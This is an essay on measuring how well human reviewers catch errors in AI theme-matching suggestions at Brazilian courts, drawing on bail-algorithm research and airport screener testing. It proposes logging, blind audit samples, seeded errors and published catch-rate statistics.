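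The way a system presents its output can change decisions even if the prediction stays the same. Bail judges in Kentucky already had a risk score for each defendant when a policy in June 2011 added a recommendation not to require money bail if the risk was low or moderate. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases on either side of the cut-off for the recommendation, before and after the change. The recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cut-off, after allowing for judges who had probably ignored the score before the policy.

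The effect also appeared where the score gave judges no new information. For defendants charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points. Albright suggests that a recommendation protects the judge because whoever designed it takes part of the blame for a bad outcome.

An analyst at a Brazilian court may feel something similar. Analysts who confirm a wrong theme can point to the software's suggestion, but they don't have that excuse if they remove a correct one. Software that listed three possible themes with the wording of each would give them less of an excuse than software that fills in "Theme 1291", even if the same model produced both screens.

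Having to justify a departure probably lowers the override rate too. RisCanvi requires a second signature, for example, although there is no figure for the same system without it. Requiring reasons can also help. Research summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that when judges in Virginia departed from a sentencing tool, Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences. Having to give reasons might have made some of those judges reconsider. A Brazilian court could keep that benefit without favouring agreement by asking analysts for a short reason whether they confirm or reject a theme.

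Public attention also changes override rates, without necessarily improving decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that bail judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Afterwards their decisions returned to normal, and the rate of missed hearings and new arrests had barely changed. If a Brazilian court measured its override rate during an inspection, the figure might be just as unrepresentative.

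There is less evidence on workload. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that research has found automation bias to depend on workload and thinking style, but the bail studies have not isolated the effect of either. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and accountability. A heavy workload probably affects analysts, but nobody knows how large the effect is in a court.

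*Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews research in which explanations sometimes made people rely on a machine too much, but reduced over-reliance when checking the output was easy compared with doing the task alone. Theme 1291 will look even more convincing if the software highlights "driver", "platform" and "contract" in the petition, but the analyst can see that the theme does not match if the software shows its wording next to the driver's request to the court.

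Confidence scores may not reliably show where the errors are. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) describes a test of three chatbots on 60 cases under Indian contract law. Meta AI was wrong with high confidence in 31.7% of the cases, Perplexity in 15% and ChatGPT in 6.7%. Meta AI often applied rules that Parliament had since amended, while rating its confidence at 9.1 out of 10 on average. A reviewer who checked only the answers marked as uncertain would have missed all of these high-confidence errors.

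### What carries over to matching appeals with themes

Errors should be much easier to measure in Brazil's theme matching than in bail. Whatever the analyst decided, a lawyer can read the driver's petition and see whether the driver asks the court to recognise her as an employee. A court can check accepted and rejected suggestions in the same way, so it doesn't need the statistical methods that bail researchers use to estimate missing outcomes.

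Dyevre and Shahvaroughi would urge some caution here because they think the correctness of a legal opinion is intrinsically hard to measure. The two lawyers in Pakistan disagreed about which opinion was better in 27% of pairs, which supports this view. But those lawyers were comparing the overall quality of opinions. Deciding whether a petition raises the question in Theme 1291 is a narrower task, and lawyers would probably agree far more often, though some appeals will be borderline.

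For the same reason, the poor record of American judges who override algorithms may not apply to theme matching. A judge who rejects a recommendation to release someone is making a forecast, often on a hunch, whereas an analyst who rejects Theme 1291 can point to the page about the blocked account. Analysts' overrides are therefore more likely to be right, at least if they read the file first.

The finding that American judges don't seem to rely too much on their tools is less likely to apply to Brazil's triage. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi excluded software that classifies cases from their review. A bail judge expects to make the decision personally and may see a bad release reported in the news. The analyst works through a long queue of texts with a suggestion already on the screen, and seldom hears about a mistake. This is closer to the position of officials in Catalonia, who confirm or modify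 a rating and nearly always confirm it.

The Spanish experiments are closer to the analyst's task because participants compared a machine's answer with documents that contradicted it. But the machine was wrong in a third of cases, which gave participants reason to distrust it. If Victor really is right about 90% of the time on its busiest themes, an analyst will often see ten or more good suggestions in a row before a bad one, and may have stopped checking for errors by then.

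## How to test whether reviewers catch errors

To find out how often its analysts accept a wrong theme, a court can have lawyers reread a random sample of finished appeals without telling them what the software suggested or what the analyst decided. It can run most of this test on last year's cases if it kept the right records.

### What to log

The case system should write one entry for each suggestion as the work happens, and nobody should be able to overwrite it.

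| What the system records | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Every theme suggested, with the software's confidence in it | To check whether the errors are mostly among the low-confidence suggestions |
| The version of the model | To keep results from before and after an update apart |
| A code for the reviewer | To compare workloads without naming anyone |
| When the suggestion appeared, when the reviewer answered, and which documents he or she opened | To find reviews that cannot have been real |
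| The analyst's entry and, separately, any later change by a second team | To see who caught an error |
| The final theme | To compare it with the right answer |
| The reason for any change | To tell a wrong theme from, say, an appeal that arrived too late |

Much of this information already exists. CNJ Resolution 615 requires case systems to display the AI models they use and the version of each. Júnior reported that judges and staff in Amazonas will declare their AI use in Projudi, the court's case system. Projudi could also store what a reviewer did with a suggestion.

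The United Kingdom's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, tells organisations in its *Human review* guidance to log each override and the reason for it. A court should have reviewers choose a reason from the same short menu whether they override or confirm the AI's output, so that the process doesn't favour agreement.

### Reading appeals blind

Before drawing a sample, the court should write down what counts as a wrong theme, how many appeals it will check and what error rate it would accept. The ICO asks for much the same in a test plan. If the court decides these points afterwards, it can dismiss embarrassing errors as borderline cases.

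Someone outside the department then draws two random samples, one of accepted suggestions and one of overrides. Lawyers from another unit receive the files without the suggestion, the analyst's form or any later order. Later orders are left out because they can reveal the theme, as an order returning the driver's appeal would by naming Theme 1291. Two lawyers read each appeal separately and choose a theme or "none". If their answers differ from each other or from the final entry, a senior lawyer compares the candidate themes without knowing who proposed which.

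The senior lawyer is there because the readers make mistakes too. If 2% of accepted themes are wrong and a lone reader misclassifies 3% of appeals, the sample would show an error rate of about 5%, and the analysts would get the blame for the reader's mistakes.

Brazil has a precedent for rechecking random samples of mass decisions. The National Social Security Institute (INSS), which pays pensions and other benefits, began doing this with its own decisions in 2021. The federal audit court (TCU) examined the programme and found that 3,563 rechecked cases were enough to draw conclusions about 2.5 million. INSS supervisors found a fault in 23% of cases and a wrong outcome in 8%.

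The supervisors could see the original decision when they chose whether to ratify it. The auditors found procedural faults in a much larger share of cases than the supervisors had recorded. Seeing the decision may have made the supervisors lenient, but they had also received no specific training for the task, so hiding the decision might not have closed the gap.

The INSS returns most of the errors it finds to the responsible employee for correction. A court that finds a wrong match should likewise tell the parties and the court that now has the case. Otherwise, a lawyer could find that the driver's appeal is waiting for the wrong ruling and record the error in a spreadsheet without anyone correcting it.

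### From two samples to a catch rate

Suppose a tool suggests themes for 10,000 appeals in a year. Analysts accept 9,600 suggestions and override 400. The court has lawyers read 300 of the appeals where analysts accepted the suggestion and 200 of those where they overrode it.

| What the lawyers find | In the sample | In the whole year |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted suggestions that were wrong | 15 of 300 | 480 of 9,600 |
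| Overridden suggestions that were wrong | 150 of 200 | 300 of 400 |
| Wrong suggestions that the analyst replaced with another wrong theme | 20 of 200 | 40 of 400 |
| Overridden suggestions that were right | 50 of 200 | 100 of 400 |

The software made 780 errors, the 480 that analysts accepted and the 300 that they overrode. The catch rate is therefore

$$\frac{300}{300 + 480} \approx 38\%$$

The software was right 9,220 times, and analysts overrode 100 of those suggestions, a wrongful override rate of 1.1%. After review, 620 appeals have the wrong theme: 480 errors the analysts missed, 100 correct suggestions they overrode, and 40 wrong suggestions they replaced with another wrong theme. Without review, 780 would have had the wrong theme, so review reduced the total by 160. If each check takes ten minutes, the analysts spent 1,667 hours on review, or more than ten hours per error avoided.

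These estimates are rough. With 15 errors in 300 acceptances, the true error rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%, which puts the catch rate between about 28% and 51%. Reading 1,200 acceptances would narrow the range for the catch rate to roughly 33% to 45% if the share of errors stayed the same.

A perfect sample also leaves some doubt. If the lawyers found no errors in 300 acceptances, the court could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1%, because

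$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

A missed-error rate of at most 1% would be very good for appellants, but it wouldn't necessarily show that reviewers are good at catching errors. Among 9,600 appeals, they could still have missed up to 96 errors. If the analysts had correctly overridden only 20 suggestions that year, their catch rate could be anywhere from 17% (20 of 116 errors) to 100%.

The workload is manageable. If two lawyers each read the same 500 appeals, at half an hour per appeal, they would need 500 hours, or about a third of one employee's working year, plus some time for the senior lawyer. The court could cut this to about 300 hours by using the second reader only when the first disagrees with the final entry, but it would then miss errors that both the analyst and the first reader made. A court with 100,000 suggestions could learn about as much from a sample of 500 appeals as a court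 with fewer.

### Rare themes and busy days

Suppose that 200 of the 9,600 acceptances are under Theme 1291. A random sample of 300 would contain about six of them. Even if a fifth of the Theme 1291 matches were wrong, there would be a 26% chance that all six in the sample were right, in which case the court would wrongly conclude that drivers' cases were being matched correctly.

A court should sample appeals from rare themes at a higher rate than appeals from common ones. If it reads 60 appeals under Theme 1291 and finds 12 errors, the error rate for that theme is probably between 12% and 32%, which is enough to act on.

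Pooling the extra appeals with the rest would distort the overall error rate. Suppose the court also reads 300 acceptances from all other themes and finds 14 errors. Pooling gives 26 errors in 360 appeals, or 7.2%. The court should instead scale up each group separately, which gives 40 errors under Theme 1291 and about 440 among the other 9,400 acceptances, for an overall rate of 5%.

Courts will also want to know whether analysts miss more errors on busy days. Comparing past days could mislead, because a busy day may bring easier appeals, such as a batch from one law firm. A fairer test is to assign analysts to lighter and heavier weeks at random. Measuring the result by blind reading would take a lot of reading, though. The lawyers would have to read about 460 appeals from each kind of week to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong acceptances from 3% to 7%.

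The same difficulty affects any precise estimate of the catch rate. If analysts catch 80 of 100 wrong suggestions, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way:

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} \approx 0.08$$

In the example, 7.8% of suggestions are wrong, so the lawyers would have to read almost 1,300 random appeals to find 100 wrong suggestions.

### Planting known errors

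The court can get wrong suggestions faster by making them deliberately. It places these suggestions, called seeded errors, among the real ones to see whether the reviewer notices.

Airports have for years tested baggage screeners with a system called threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. When the screener presses the button for a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener checks the image of the bag again without it.

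*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million tests in which fake threats were inserted into the X-ray images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport. It compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the fake threats had about one and a half times the odds of passing a covert test, so the inserted images measured some of the skill needed to catch real items.

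The projected items also made screeners look better than they were. Screeners found 79% of the items in covert tests but a larger share of the projected ones. Some projections look artificial, and screeners may come to recognise images they have seen before. A court could easily make the same mistake by using seeded errors that are too easy to spot. Any analyst would notice Theme 1291 on a tax appeal, so a high catch rate on such errors would be little evidence that analysts catch real ones. The best errors to seed are ones the software has made, such as attaching an employment theme to an appeal about a blocked account. The blind sample will supply some of these, and the court should keep replacing old ones so that analysts don't learn to recognise them.

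Seeded errors are most useful for comparisons. With about 80 in each kind of week, a court would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%. Detecting the smaller difference above would take 920 blind readings.

A planted error must never harm a litigant. The safest method is to copy a closed case, give it a new number and a wrong theme, and put it in the analyst's queue. Nobody's rights depend on the answer, and the copy can continue to the second team to test those reviewers too. The court has to keep the copies out of its statistics and the software's training data.

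Testing with live cases is more realistic than using closed ones, but riskier. The system would show the analyst a wrong theme for the driver's real appeal, withdraw it once the analyst answered, and ask for a fresh review. It would also have to block any draft until then, because at the STF a signed order goes out automatically. Without that block, a software fault could send the driver's appeal away under the wrong theme. Closed cases avoid this risk, and most courts have plenty of them.

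Analysts should know that tests take place, as the airport's screeners did, but not which appeals are tests. Knowing this may make them more careful than usual. Even if they didn't know, seeding could change their behaviour, because it makes errors more common and research has found that people are worse at spotting things that rarely appear. Greater vigilance is good for appellants, but the measured catch rate applies only while the seeding continues. Blind samples from before the seeding began are a better guide to ordinary work.

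### What to do about a low catch rate

Courts can respond in several ways, none of which anyone seems to have tested on theme matching.

| Remedy | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a theme before seeing the suggestion | Most of the time saved by the software | Helped first judgments in a Spanish experiment, but not final ones |
| Send doubtful appeals to senior staff | Senior staff's time | Depends on whether doubt predicts error |
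| Limit the number of suggestions per day | More analysts or a longer queue | Airports limit screening time, but no figures from courts |
| Rotate reviewers between tasks | Some loss of expertise | Common at airports, but no figures from courts |
| Automate the match and audit it | Errors that nobody sees before the order issues | Mixed results from social security |

The Spanish experiments suggested that if a reviewer chooses a theme before seeing the software's choice, a second person needs to settle disagreements between the two. A court could hide the software's suggestion in a random 5% of appeals instead of all of them. If matching an appeal to a theme takes 31 minutes without the suggestion instead of ten, doing this for 500 appeals a year would take 175 extra hours. The sample would give the court a running estimate of how often the software errs and some training labels that the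 software had not influenced.

The blind sample can show whether it makes sense to send doubtful appeals to senior staff. If the tenth of suggestions with the lowest confidence contains 60% of the errors, a senior analyst who reads those appeals could catch most of the court's errors. If it contains only 10%, choosing appeals by confidence works no better than choosing them at random. The court could also choose appeals by theme. In the example, reading all 200 acceptances under Theme 1291 at the old pace would take 103 hours and could correct up to 40 errors. Correcting all 40 would take less than three hours per error, compared with more than ten in ordinary review.

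Aviation offers a model for limiting review volume. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, quotes a European Union rule that people who screen cabin baggage should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, followed by a break of at least ten. Courts shouldn't copy those numbers, because screeners look at each image for seconds while an appeal takes minutes. But the rule shows that a regulator can limit how long people check a machine's images rather than leave it to each employer. Rotating analysts between matching and other work would also break up long stretches of review, though an analyst who changes subject too often may never learn which appeals fall outside Theme 1291.

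Automation deserves serious thought if the audit shows that review prevents almost no errors. The TCU found faults in 10.94% of automatic benefit denials and 13.20% of manual ones, according to Correio da Manhã (2025). The software may not have been better than the staff, because the manual denials were from 2023 and the automatic ones from early 2024, and the automated claims were probably simpler. Anota Manaus reported that another 28.64% of the automatic denials had inconsistencies that could have led to a wrong refusal.

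INSS's internal audit, *Automação da análise dos requerimentos de benefícios* (2026), examined 261 automatic denials and found that 110 rested on answers from the applicant that conflicted with the applicant's own documents or with official records. Someone who read the file might have noticed the conflict. Management had set a target of deciding 55% of claims automatically by the end of 2025, but had not built enough monitoring to know how well the automation worked. A court that wants to replace reviewers with audits should have the audits running before it removes the reviewers.

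The CNJ's rules would not let a court return appeals without human supervision. But if an audit found that analysts caught none of the errors, the court would already be relying on the software alone while paying analysts to approve its output. The court could either make the review work or ask the CNJ for permission to stop it. Either would be better for appellants than a review that only appears to check the software's decisions.

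### Objections

Judges may fear that auditors will second-guess their decisions. The test can avoid most of this by measuring how well analysts match cases to themes and reporting one result per tool. An auditor who finds a wrong theme can't change a signed order, and shouldn't be able to. The auditor can only tell the litigant, who can then ask a judge to let her case proceed. The judge is free to refuse.

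Analysts have a better reason to worry, because managers may use the results to punish individuals. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their projection scores, and Amazonas has set sanctions for undeclared AI use. Most courts would have too few tests per analyst to justify punishing individuals. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 tests per screener for a first indication of who was better, and an average of 214 to reach the minimum reliability they consider acceptable when a score has consequences.

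If a court plants 200 errors a year among the cases of 20 analysts, each analyst gets ten. Even if every analyst is equally good and catches 80% of errors on average, there is about an even chance that at least one will miss half or more of their ten by chance. The 200 errors together measure the group's catch rate to within about six points. The court should therefore publish the group's result and give individual results only to the analyst and a trainer. There is a precedent for separating monitoring from discipline, since the CNJ's committee monitors breaches without disciplining anyone.

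Some analysts may override more suggestions to look diligent. A test with only planted errors would reward this, since an analyst who rejects everything catches them all. The court can avoid rewarding it by adding closed cases with *correct* suggestions. Given 50 wrong and 50 correct suggestions, an analyst who rejects one in ten at random will reject about five of each, while a careful analyst might reject 40 of the wrong ones and one of the correct ones. The airport data had no such control, because the system did not record false alarms separately from bags that screeners rejected for other reasons, such as too much liquid.

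The objection most likely to stop an audit is the staff time it takes. The TCU concluded that the INSS had neglected quality control because checking would have left fewer people to reduce the queue. Staff bonuses depended on completed tasks, regardless of quality. In 2021, about 57% of the staff who decided claims had none of their work rechecked. An 8% rate of wrong outcomes in 2.5 million cases comes to about 200,000 people, some of whom will have gone to court. The TCU expected better checking to reduce the number of lawsuits. A court that saves 500 hours by not auditing its matches may likewise spend more than 500 hours handling complaints, though nobody can tell without an audit.

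### Figures to publish

Anyone who oversees AI recommendations in bulk should measure the quality of review separately for each outcome, because an average would hide differences between them. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* guidance describes a hiring process in which a manager considers the successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. Only the first decision involves meaningful human review.

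The INSS sample has a similar gap. The TCU reports that supervisors declined to ratify 253 of 1,979 denials (12.8%) but only 26 of 1,584 grants (1.6%). For theme matching, the outcome to watch is the return of an appeal under a theme, because nobody at the STF looks at that appeal again.

Overseers should also repeat the test whenever the software improves. Reviewers who see fewer errors may miss a larger share of them, so a catch rate measured on the old model could overstate how many errors they catch with a better one. Overseers should also look more closely when reviewers almost always agree with the AI. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the regulator wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and cannot show that they assessed its output. Their decisions might legally count as fully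 automated. The regulator also wanted reviewers to be confident that they would not be penalised for overriding the AI.

A single quality score is not enough, because it doesn't separate wrong outcomes from formal faults, and that distinction matters to someone who has been refused a pension. INSS (2026) told journalists that 84% of the analyses it checked in 2025 met its standards, but didn't say how many of the other 16% had the wrong outcome. In the 2021 sample, about a third of the faulty cases did.

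For each tool, a court should publish the number of suggestions and overrides, and define what counts as an override. It should also publish the size of each blind sample and the number of errors found, so that others can check the arithmetic. It can use these figures to report the catch rate, the wrongful override rate and the remaining error, with their margins of error, alongside the error rate the software would have had without review. It should report results from seeded errors separately because they tend to overstate how well reviewers catch errors. It should also give separate figures for each theme with enough sampled appeals.

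None of this would identify an analyst or a litigant. Resolution 615 already allows the court or the CNJ's AI committee to order an external audit of the information a court publishes about a tool. The bar association, prosecutors and public defenders are entitled to see audit and monitoring reports, so the driver's lawyer could ask the bar association to request the reports on the tool that sorted her appeal.
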